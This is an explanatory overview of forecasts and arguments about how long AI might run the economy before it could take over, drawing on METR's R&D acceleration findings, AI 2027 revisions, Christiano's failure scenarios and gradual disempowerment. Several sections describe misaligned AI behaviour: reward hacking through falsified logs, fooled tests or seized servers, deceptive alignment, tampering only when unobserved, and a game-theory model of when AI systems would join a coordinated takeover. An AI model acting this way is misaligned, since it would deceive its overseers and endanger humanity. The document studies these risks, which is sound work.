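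Tom Davidson, who had earlier built an economic model of takeoff, now works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), he and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2 for *r*, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and assumed that *r* would fall as software approached its physical limits. They thought it about 60% likely that AI-run research would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about 20% likely that it would fit in more than ten. The range for *r* covers everything from progress that fades rapidly to progress that accelerates rapidly, so little can be concluded from the central estimate alone.

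Critics have focused on experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well research labour can substitute for computing power. In their baseline model, it substitutes well. When they accounted for the need for useful experiments to grow with the largest models, labour and computing power became complements, so extra labour achieves little without extra chips. The same data therefore supported opposite answers, depending on what counts as a useful experiment.

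The length of the interval depends partly on how many doublings separate research automation from joint takeover capability. If four are enough, they would take ten months at *r* = 1.2 and twenty at *r* = 0.7, and in either case would probably be over before most firms had reorganised. If ten are needed, the same difference in *r* could determine whether AI runs the economy for a decade before it can take over.

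### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct measurement of this feedback. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

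The part of the case that METR could publish depends on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less closely tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

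Faster progress shows a feedback loop only if AI caused it. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain it. It also thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. An earlier acceleration seems to have had a different cause. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures since 2023, apparently because developers had introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

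Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone looking only at released models could see one sudden step, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks the scores of the company's unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

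If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, as Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from both better software and more training compute. If the two had been contributing equally and compute growth stayed the same, software would have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. She then squares this figure because she treats labour and experiments as equally important, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. They have also been using up the easier ideas more quickly, so she arrives at about ten.

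Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, close to Cotra's estimate, but self-reports may be unreliable. In an earlier METR experiment, which Kokotajlo described to Rodriguez, experienced programmers believed that AI tools were making them faster when the tools were slowing them down. Their tools were much weaker than today's, and most of them had little practice with them, so the experiment is better evidence of how well people judge their own speed than of what AI can do now.

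The assessment found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers saw "signs of life". In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models.

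Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the feedback into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. He thinks the METR assessment gives strong evidence about the first stage, because labour rose faster than he expected given the gain in benchmark scores. He also raised his estimate of the third stage a little.

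Davidson changed his mind least about the second stage, where experiments could become the bottleneck. A doubling of the pace of AI progress without faster compute growth is evidence against the view that extra labour is almost useless on its own. But it doesn't test the view he finds more plausible, that a shortage of chips stops the acceleration at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that an explosion of AI progress has become more likely but "could still go either way".

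### AI 2027 and its revisions

AI 2027, which Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, turns the fast side's argument into a dated scenario. A fictional company automates coding early in 2027, then AI research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. In the darker of the scenario's two endings, AI spends about two years advising governments and building a robot economy, then kills humanity with biological weapons in 2030.

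In that ending, people have probably lost their last real chance to intervene by late 2027, when the company decides to continue with a system it has reason to distrust. If control becomes irrecoverable then, there is no interval, because the robot economy comes afterwards. There seems to be an interval of a year or more if the loss of control is dated to the first deaths instead, because AI runs much of the economy before anyone dies.

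The authors have moved their dates in both directions since then.

| Date of forecast | What the authors expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027 |
| September 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for superintelligence is 2029, with a 10–20% chance of a long plateau |
| February 2026 | The same takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029, if progress continues at 65% of the scenario's pace |
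| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than before |
| November 2026 | AI that replaces all human AI researchers probably arrives in 2027 |

The 65% comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in which Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened. By July, newer data had raised the figure to about 75%. They warned that slower growth in computing power and staff could delay the takeoff further, before counting any help from AI. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecast in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* after coding agents improved faster than they had expected. The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), changed the methods more than the dates. It added estimates based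 on how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knew how long a task an AI would have to manage before it could replace them.

METR's assessment prompted the biggest change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which put events five months ahead of the original scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. The term refers roughly to AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without its AI ones.

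They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. So in their forecast, research automation and the ability to automate most of the economy could be less than a year apart. The forecast doesn't cover how long firms would take to make the change, so it doesn't date the start of the interval. But if AI kept improving at that rate while firms reorganised, the interval might never start.

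The latest revision depends heavily on one assessment of one company, and most of the key evidence for that assessment is secret. The forecasters acknowledge that they wrote quickly and have not worked out why their model was wrong. Their dates have moved by a year or more in each direction since April 2025, so relying on any one of them would be unwise. Their view that takeoff will be short has changed much less, and it depends more on the feedback model than on the news.

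### Long tasks and ordinary work

METR also measures how long a task AI can complete. It tests models on tasks that skilled people have also done. A model's time horizon is how long those people take on tasks the model completes half the time. In Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), the best public models reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. This is evidence about how soon AI could take over research. It is weaker evidence about adoption, because most jobs do not come with clear instructions and an automatic check.

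The same update included tasks that require judgement, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If people still have to choose what to study next, that could limit AI-run research, even if models can complete much longer coding tasks.

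Code that passes a test may still be unfit for use. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 check of AI agents' code changes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests. The people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers work inside the company. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded 79% of the time at checking training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

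The writer Ramez Naam argues that such figures undermine the fast forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with estimates derived from METR's trend. The estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. AI 2027's original projections are more than 110 times too long for both. Naam also finds that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied.

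His comparison seriously undermines treating a benchmark horizon as the length of job a firm can hand over. It is weaker evidence about research speed. A company whose researchers work several times as fast by delegating hour-long tasks to AI agents could still shorten the time until AI is capable of takeover, even though those agents can't manage a week's work alone.

Google DeepMind's figures support the slow case more directly. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But a month later, The News International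 reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in its recent gains.

The October finding and the November remark are hard to reconcile unless things changed quickly or they reflect different standards. An interview is weaker evidence than a measurement. Google DeepMind may also be behind Anthropic in using AI for research, in which case averaging the two would be misleading. A single developer with a strong feedback loop could bring takeover capability sooner for everyone, while economic automation would still depend on thousands of firms and public bodies changing how they work.

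## How control could be lost after AI is deployed everywhere

If AI comes to run most of the economy before it is able to take over, it is still not obvious how people would lose control, or how soon. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) described the route to catastrophe that he considers most likely. He called his conclusions speculative, with probabilities in the tens of percent, and said that some risk would remain even if almost any one step of the argument were dropped.

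### From ordinary use to dependence

By the time anything goes wrong in Christiano's account, AI systems design and run factories, warehouses and data centres. They write most new code, handle complicated lawsuits, make most financial trades and run most investment firms, and they would do the fighting in a war. People still work in these fields, but they depend on AI to tell them what is going on and advise them.

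Christiano gave no date for this, but he said that if AI's economic impact doubled every year, it would not take long to go from billions of dollars to trillions. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, which would take ten years at that rate, or about four and a half if the impact grew as fast as the leading AI companies' revenue did in 2025. Most of that growth would come before the interval begins.

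Hardly anyone would understand in detail the fields that AI runs. The AI systems would be fast and numerous, and each would have seen far more data about its field than any person has. A company that installs an AI system today usually has to understand the work first, but AI could take over that step too. Christiano does not think this ignorance is bad in itself. Most people already have no idea how an Amazon warehouse works and trust that somebody does, but in his scenario no human would know.

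Developers would rely more and more on training AI by outcomes, because people can judge a decision's results even when they can't evaluate the decision directly. They would try what the system proposes, measure what happens, and adjust the system to produce more of the results they like. AI would also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, and most of the work in policing and defence, where events move quickly and opponents deliberately make them hard to follow.

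Christiano expects that even in futures that go well, these systems will at some point be able to take control if they all try. In those futures, people wait to reach that point until they have good reason to be confident that the systems will not try. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, he therefore does not treat reaching it as the moment of failure. When an audience member suggested that people already depend on machines to this extent, Christiano replied that if every deep-learning system had turned on humanity in early 2023, people would probably have been fine.

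### Why many systems might turn at once

The systems would also need a motive to take control, and outcome-based training could give them one by encouraging reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the score did not intend. An AI that writes code might flatter its reviewer, write code that fools the reviewer's tests, falsify the logs, or take over the server so that nobody can find out what went wrong. In the extreme case, AI systems would together disempower humanity, which would permanently prevent people from lowering their scores.

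Christiano does not expect systems to move steadily through this list. If people catch an AI tampering with a server, they will penalise it. The AI may then learn not to tamper, or to tamper only when nobody will be able to catch and correct it. Both behaviours avoid the penalty, and he says it is unclear which one training would produce.

He also describes deceptive alignment, in which an AI has an unrelated goal, such as its own survival, and behaves well in training so that its developers won't change that goal. Once it has a chance to take over, it no longer has that reason to behave well.

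With either motive, each system does as people ask only as long as other AI systems would stop or report an attempted takeover. A takeover becomes possible for all of these systems at the same time. If developers have trained their most capable systems in similar ways, and those systems share the same flaw, they could fail together.

### The two parts of *What failure looks like*

The talk developed an idea that Christiano had published four years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019). The post's two parts describe different problems.

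Part I is about optimising what people can measure. Trial and error can find the message most likely to make Bob vote for Alice, but it can't establish whether electing her would help create the society he wants. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it can search enormous numbers of strategies for whatever improves the measured figure.

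For a while, people notice the problem and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to do this unaided, so they leave that job to trial and error as well. Companies profit by manipulating customers and regulators, police forces suppress complaints, and advisers persuade investors that their money is doing good. People do get richer for a time, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. A country that holds back falls behind economically and militarily.

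Part II is about AI systems that seek influence. Training tries out a vast number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will score well, because good scores lead people to use it more. When people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, they reward seeming nice. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he thought it very plausible that they would appear by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it. Jan Kulveit, who later co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, suggested in a comment that seeking influence might take extra computation, in which case pressure to keep AI cheap would help suppress it.

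Influence-seeking AI systems would at first make themselves useful and look harmless. Their incentives would change once people could no longer recover from many of them failing together. *What failure looks like* places the catastrophe in a vulnerable period, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible. A few systems would fail, leaving the rest in less familiar conditions, which would cause more of them to fail. People could also lose control quietly. A general might give an order and find that nothing happens, and the attempt to restore control might then fail for the same reason.

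Part I doesn't require AI that seeks power, but Christiano said in a later comment that he counts its catastrophic versions as a form of power-seeking by misaligned AI. He also said that power-seeking, the subject of Part II, is the main way the loss of control becomes permanent.

The researcher Carl Shulman doubted that the world could stay in Part I for long. He argued that if AI were fairly well aligned, people would immediately use it to align AI better and undo most of the manipulation. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly everything. Rohin Shah was fairly hopeful about Part I because AI might improve human reasoning as its own abilities grew. If Shulman is right, the slow decline in Part I would soon lead to a good or a terrible outcome, so it cannot by itself explain a long delay between AI's deployment and the loss of control.

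Shulman also complained that the post left readers thinking no robot armies were involved. Christiano agreed that robot armies are important to Part II, and that controlling the military is a central example of what he means by influence. But he expected people to lose control before robots could defeat a united humanity, because humanity would not be united and there are easier ways to win.

### A coordination game

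In the 2023 talk, Christiano compared the AI systems to people deciding whether to join a revolt or a coup. If each system expects the others to keep working for people, it has good reason to do the same, because the others would defeat it if it rebelled alone. If each expects the others to rebel, it risks little by joining them. Game theorists call each of these self-confirming patterns an equilibrium.

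A small game, which is an illustration and not Christiano's own, makes this more precise. An AI system that joins a takeover gains *G* if the takeover succeeds and loses *L* if it fails, perhaps because people shut the system down. If it stays out, it gains and loses nothing. With a chance of success *p*, joining is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is positive only if

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

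Suppose a system would lose three times as much from a failed takeover as it would gain from a successful one. It would then join only if it estimated the chance of success at more than 75%.

The chance that a takeover succeeds depends on what the other AI systems do. Suppose it succeeds if at least 60% of systems join. A system with no information about the others might treat every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely. It would then estimate a 40% chance of success and stay out. If a takeover needed only 10%, the system would estimate a 90% chance and join.

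People who are busy fighting a war are easier to overpower, so fewer AI systems have to join a takeover attempt for it to succeed. They are also less able to find and punish the systems behind a failed attempt, which reduces *L*.

| Situation | Share that must join | Chance of success | Chance a system requires | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace, takeover hard | 60% | 40% | 75% | No |
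| Peace, takeover easy | 10% | 90% | 75% | Yes |
| War, failure costs the same | 30% | 70% | 75% | No |
| War, failure costs half as much | 30% | 70% | 60% | Yes |

A takeover can also begin with a few systems and spread. Once some have openly rebelled, the others must decide whether to join without knowing what the rest will do. If a takeover needs 60% of systems and failure would be bad for the rebels, about 47% have to rebel before the others find it worthwhile to follow. If it needs 30%, about 7% are enough. Christiano describes a cascade in which some systems start behaving strangely, human control looks weaker, and more systems decide it is time to rebel. Systems might also tell one another their plans.

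AI systems that would never join a takeover can prevent one if there are enough of them. If a takeover needs 60% of AI systems to join, it is impossible once more than 40% are reliably loyal to people. If it needs 10%, more than 90% have to be loyal. A shared flaw is so dangerous because it could leave too few loyal systems. A world with many independent kinds of AI would probably contain some loyal ones, but a world that runs on copies of two or three models might not.

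The game assumes that all systems are equally powerful and know nothing about each other. In a comment on the 2019 post, AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned the assumption of equal stakes, arguing that the systems with the most influence have the most to lose and so should police the others. The world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that does not make simultaneous coups likely. In the game, a system that would lose nine times what it could gain needs a 90% chance of success.

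Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that staying loyal may also be risky, because a system might expect people to take back the influence it has gained. If a system would lose *C* by staying loyal, it joins when *p* exceeds (*L* − *C*) / (*L* + *G*). With *L* at three times *G* and *C* equal to *G*, the threshold for *p* falls from 75% to 50%. Dai also pointed to China's warlord era, when many military commanders broke away at around the same time without much of an agreement between them.

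Ngo answered that coordination would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. He later became more sceptical of the whole scenario because the post never specifies what AI would have to control before people could not recover, which might be the armed forces or basic infrastructure. This is a serious gap for anyone estimating when the interval would end.

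This standoff could do more than anything else in Christiano's account to make the interval last for years, because AI systems might be able to take over and still not do so. If only a major shock could break the standoff, and such shocks had a 20% chance of happening each year, people would have about a one in three chance of getting through five years without one. But as AI runs more armies, ministries and data centres, a takeover would probably require a smaller share of systems to act together, and Christiano says that the situation becomes less stable as a takeover becomes easier.

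### Would smarter agents be worse agents?

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to Christiano's 2019 post, the economist Robin Hanson says he thinks Christiano's scenario leaves out what economists know about delegation. When a person (the principal) hires someone to help (the agent), the agent knows and does things that the principal cannot see. The agent can use this advantage to earn more than the job would otherwise pay, and economists call the extra an agency rent.

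Hanson finds it plausible that these losses grow roughly in line with everything else. If AI lets people do twice as much, they would lose about twice as much to their agents and still come out ahead. He argues that Christiano is right only if the losses grow so much faster than the benefits that better agents leave people catastrophically worse off. He knows of no support for this among economists, whose models typically assume perfectly rational agents and still find modest rents. He gives the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs advisers. He thinks it is far from obvious that the child would do worse with cleverer advisers, and suspects it would do better.

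Hanson also lists factors that do make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy information about results, and easy coordination between agents. All of these are common in the world Christiano describes. The research Hanson relies on therefore gives some reason to worry about large numbers of similar AI systems, even if it gives none to worry about intelligence itself.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, discussed the example of the child monarch in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. Richard III, the official protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, who became king of Ayutthaya (in modern Thailand) at about ten years old, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. Armstrong argues that economists study agents in places where courts and rivals punish serious betrayal, and that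 Hanson assumes something will be able to punish AI too. One reader objected that a list of deposed children proves little unless children lose their thrones more often than adults do. This objection weakens the examples, but Armstrong's argument about punishment does not depend on them.

*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), by Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, reviews the economic research. They asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous agency rents, and he said it did not. Ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer, and people would get richer too, much as Americans gain from a rising China, unless a conflict followed. The catastrophe comes later, when the systems use the influence they have built up. If an employee buys a gun with his wages and shoots his employer, the murder is not an agency rent, so models of agency rents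 will not predict it.

Carlier and Davidson also looked for models in which the principal is less capable than the agent. After an extensive search and conversations with several specialists, they found two. So economists have hardly studied whether a large gap in intelligence is dangerous, and Carlier and Davidson conclude that the existing research provides little evidence either way.

A better argument on Hanson's side, which Carlier and Davidson attribute to the researcher Ben Garfinkel, challenges Part I. Since the industrial revolution, people have relied on a growing number of imperfect measures and pursued them harder, yet life has kept improving. Anyone who expects this to reverse has to explain what AI changes. Christiano answers that people would no longer be able to recognise and replace bad measures, but this has not yet happened on the scale he describes.

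Competition could also keep agency rents small, since copying an AI is much easier than training another human expert. AI systems that earned almost nothing for themselves would gain influence slowly, if at all, so the interval between widespread deployment and loss of control could be long. But small rents offer less protection against a coup, because a system that people have put in charge of air defences already controls them, even if it has earned nothing.

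Some recent work uses Hanson's framework to argue that the risks are serious. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies the economics and law of agency to AI that carries out complex tasks with little human involvement. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends the analysis to AI systems that delegate to one another, and its main case is an AI that secretly pursues its own goals. In Christiano's world, where AI is mostly monitored by other AI, much of the delegation would be between AI systems.

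### What Christiano says about timing

Christiano has been more specific about timing in comments and interviews than in his two main accounts. In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, he admitted that Part I is misleading about how long things take. He expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before an explosion in technology, so the whole period might seem brief to an onlooker. He wrote that if people had a Dyson sphere (a vast array of solar collectors around the Sun) in 2050, it was not clear that anyone would care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He estimated that the gap between things going badly wrong and a robot takeover would be perhaps on the order of a year.

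That year starts when people can no longer steer society, which could be well after AI begins to run the economy. Christiano also thought developers might prevent the most obvious failures for "a long subjective time". If AI does years' worth of thinking in a month, that period could be short in calendar time.

In April 2023 he posted a set of probabilities on LessWrong. Several of them cover the ten years after people build powerful AI, which he defined as AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

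| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| — by AI systems that people built | 15% |
| — later, by smarter AI that those systems built | 7% |
| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI, for any reason | 20% |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

Christiano warned that these numbers have about half a significant figure and that he gives different ones on different days. Only the 15% has much to do with his own research. The estimates also assume that people try to prevent a takeover. If nobody tried, he would raise the 15% to about 50%. He told Daniel Filan on AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast, that failing to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation, which is a different quantity but reflects a similar level of concern.

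The table gives no time limit for a takeover, and a reader asked whether the 7% referred to one that might happen much later. Christiano replied that almost all of the takeover probability falls within ten years of powerful AI, though his views were not precise enough to distinguish a takeover in that period from one at any time. So even a takeover by a later generation of AI would probably come within that decade. If people were still in control after ten years, he would presumably think most of the danger had passed.

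Ten years is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. A takeover in the first month would fit these numbers as well as one in the ninth year. The ten years also start at a different point. The interval would be longer if AI did most of the economy's cognitive work before it made all human labour obsolete, and shorter if adoption were slow.

Only 22 percentage points of the 46% are for AI takeover. The other 24 or so are for futures that people ruin in some other way. Not all of these futures involve humans losing control to AI, so the 46% is weak evidence of how long losing control would take.

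Christiano came closest to estimating the length of the interval in October 2023, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He gave a 15% chance that AI able to build a Dyson sphere would exist by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, noted that this left only about two years between AI that could do all human cognitive work and AI that could build the sphere. Christiano said that a couple of years was perhaps at the long end among the podcast's guests. He said the gap was more like weeks or months if Patel meant literally all cognitive work, but that AI would be earning high wages relative to people well before then.

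The couple of years seems to start at that earlier stage, which is close to economic automation. AI that could build a Dyson sphere could surely overpower humanity, so AIs should be jointly capable of takeover within the same couple of years. Christiano similarly said that by the time anyone has a good trend for how much paid work AI does, the world may be one or two years from "the end of days".

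He was vaguer about his median scenario for failure. In it, people understand less and less about how the world works over "a fair amount of time", which he didn't quantify. The failure is then probably abrupt. One version resembles an ordinary coup, with AI running much of the army. People can't switch off their robots during a war because the enemy has robots too. He also expects some people to help the AI systems, because AI has fooled or coerced them or because they are willing to accept the risk.

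Keeping AI out of the armed forces would not necessarily delay a loss of control by much. Christiano argued that an AI that escaped human control would have no scruples about using AI in war, so the more people held back, the greater its advantage would be. He suggested that Yudkowsky avoids talking about killer robots because a world without them would meet some other disaster perhaps four months later. His 2022 remark about AI confined to research supports the same conclusion.

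Christiano is less confident of a very fast takeoff than Shulman is. He put the chance of the rapid, software-driven version at 20% or 30% and guessed that Shulman would say about 60%. Takeoff would be gentler if AI and people spent a long time doing complementary work, or if better software became harder to find. Either could delay the point when AI systems could jointly take over by more than a couple of years. Without such a delay, Christiano's dates imply an interval of at most a few years, unless the AI systems remain in their standoff long after they could have won.

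## How people could lose economic power without an AI revolt

In Christiano's accounts, people lose control for good because AI systems seek power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose it even if no AI system ever tried to take it. They expect AI to replace people step by step in work, decision-making, art and even companionship, because it will be cheaper or better. Eventually the economy and the state would no longer need people and would have little reason to look after them. The six authors include Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague and David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto. They released the paper in January 2025 and published a version that July, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

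### The six claims

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without meaning to, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought instead, both sorts of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
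4. Where a system already rewards something that harms people, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread. A company can turn money into political influence, and political influence into more money.
6. If several systems drift together, people will probably end up disempowered, perhaps so badly that they cannot keep themselves alive.

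The authors use "alignment" for how well any system, from a chatbot to a country, satisfies people's wants. Explicit alignment comes from people deliberately steering the system, while implicit alignment comes from the system's need for people. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, agricultural scientists, transport workers and baristas keep a long supply chain going, mostly for their own benefit. The customer can pay because somebody else needs the customer's work. This arrangement mostly serves human wants even though nobody has to design it to.

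Implicit alignment has also limited how bad things could get. Even the cruellest states relied on living, working subjects, and a society that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this limit.

The second claim is hard to test because no large society has ever run without human labour, so nobody has seen what happens when implicit alignment disappears. The step from the third claim to the sixth is more doubtful, because a system that no longer relies on human labour may still serve people for other reasons. If people still own the companies and the law still protects their property, they may keep benefiting from the economy without contributing labour.

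### From wages to spending

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved on to more complicated ones. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but somebody has to know which calculation to do. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, think AI could differ because it might learn to do the more complicated tasks too. Displaced workers would then have no other work to move up to.

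Firms would begin by giving AI routine tasks. Once AI made better and faster decisions than people about investment and supplies too, firms that had a person check every decision would fall behind those that did not. Firms can also copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must obey minimum-wage and safety laws and pay social security contributions for their staff, but few equivalent rules apply to AI.

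People could lose some economic power before AI is good enough to do their work. If students and employers expect AI to take over an occupation, they have less reason to spend time and money on training for it. Fewer people then learn the skills, so firms need AI more than they otherwise would.

As wages shrink, workers have less to spend, and companies gain less by catering to them. People also lose ways to apply pressure. An employer can replace strikers with AI, and a boycott hurts a company less when the boycotters have little to spend. An industry that people refuse to work in for moral reasons can use AI instead.

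AI would meanwhile take over decisions about the money that remains. Companies would use it to choose employees, suppliers and investments, and shoppers would rely on its recommendations. Human preferences would therefore count for less, even where people were still paying. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could supervise these decisions, because AI would make them too fast and on too large a scale. They add that some AI systems might in effect own themselves.

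The argument about competition is strongest for delegating decisions to AI. A firm that insists on human approval for every purchase may well lose customers, but it is much less obvious that a firm would lose them by paying its profits to human shareholders.

### If labour's share fell to 10%

Kulveit and colleagues start from two figures for the United States. Payments for work make up about 60% of output, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. They do not calculate how consumer spending's share would change if the share paid for work collapsed, but a rough version is easy to work out.

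Let *w* be labour's share of output, and suppose households spend everything they earn from work. Let *k* be the fraction of all other income that reaches households, as dividends, rent, pensions or benefits, and that they then spend. Consumer spending as a share of output is

*w* + *k*(1 − *w*).

With *w* at 60%, consumer spending comes to 70% only if *k* is 25%. Now let *w* fall to 10%.

| Labour share | Share of other income that households receive and spend | Consumer spending, as a share of output |
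|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 70% |
| 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 25% | 32.5% |
| 10% | 67% | 70% |

If households still receive and spend a quarter of non-labour income, their spending falls to less than a third of output. To keep it at 70%, they would have to receive and spend two thirds of that income. A new tax of about 56% on non-labour income could achieve this if the proceeds went to people who spent all of them and households still spent a quarter of what remained after the tax.

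The table doesn't show how many people do the spending. Consumer spending could stay at 70% because everybody owns shares, or because a few thousand families buy extraordinary luxuries. A household with no shares or benefits depends entirely on its wages.

If output grows tenfold while labour's share falls from 60% to 10%, total wages still rise by two thirds. If households spend 32.5% of the larger output, they consume more than four times as much as before, but they direct a much smaller part of what the economy makes. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. People keep considerable wealth and growth looks strong, but a growing share of output goes into vast computing infrastructure and calculations that no human understands or wants.

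Absolute disempowerment means people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that is rich overall. AI systems also use land, energy and raw materials, and they can outbid people for these resources if they use them more productively. In the example above, wages rise by two thirds, so if food prices double, workers can afford less food than before despite the tenfold growth. The economy might also stop maintaining supply chains that only people depend on.

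Consumer spending can fall because owners are reinvesting profits they could later choose to spend, so a fall does not prove either condition. Relative disempowerment requires that people have lost the ability to redirect the investment, and spending figures do not measure that ability.

### Why the process looks slow

The main text of *Gradual Disempowerment* gives no dates of its own for this process and no estimate of how long it would take. Kulveit and colleagues also don't specify a level of labour share, or of any other measure, beyond which people could not recover. They list finding such thresholds among the questions for future research.

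The interval is long because the scenario excludes sudden jumps in AI's abilities and coordinated power-seeking, the events most likely to cut the process short. Without them, people lose control only as fast as firms reorganise, workers leave and governments change their laws. Excluding them is a sensible way to study a danger that others had neglected, but it gives no reason to expect a long interval in the real world. Even within the scenario, "gradual" means that people lose control in many small steps, and AI-run firms might take those steps quickly.

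According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, *Gradual Disempowerment* and several similar accounts assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption. A long decline then requires AI systems that remain able to seize power for years but do not, as does a long interval in Christiano's account. One of *Gradual Disempowerment*'s authors has said in an online discussion that gradual disempowerment is interesting partly because it makes a takeover more likely. In that case, the gradual process might last only a few years before something abrupt ended it.

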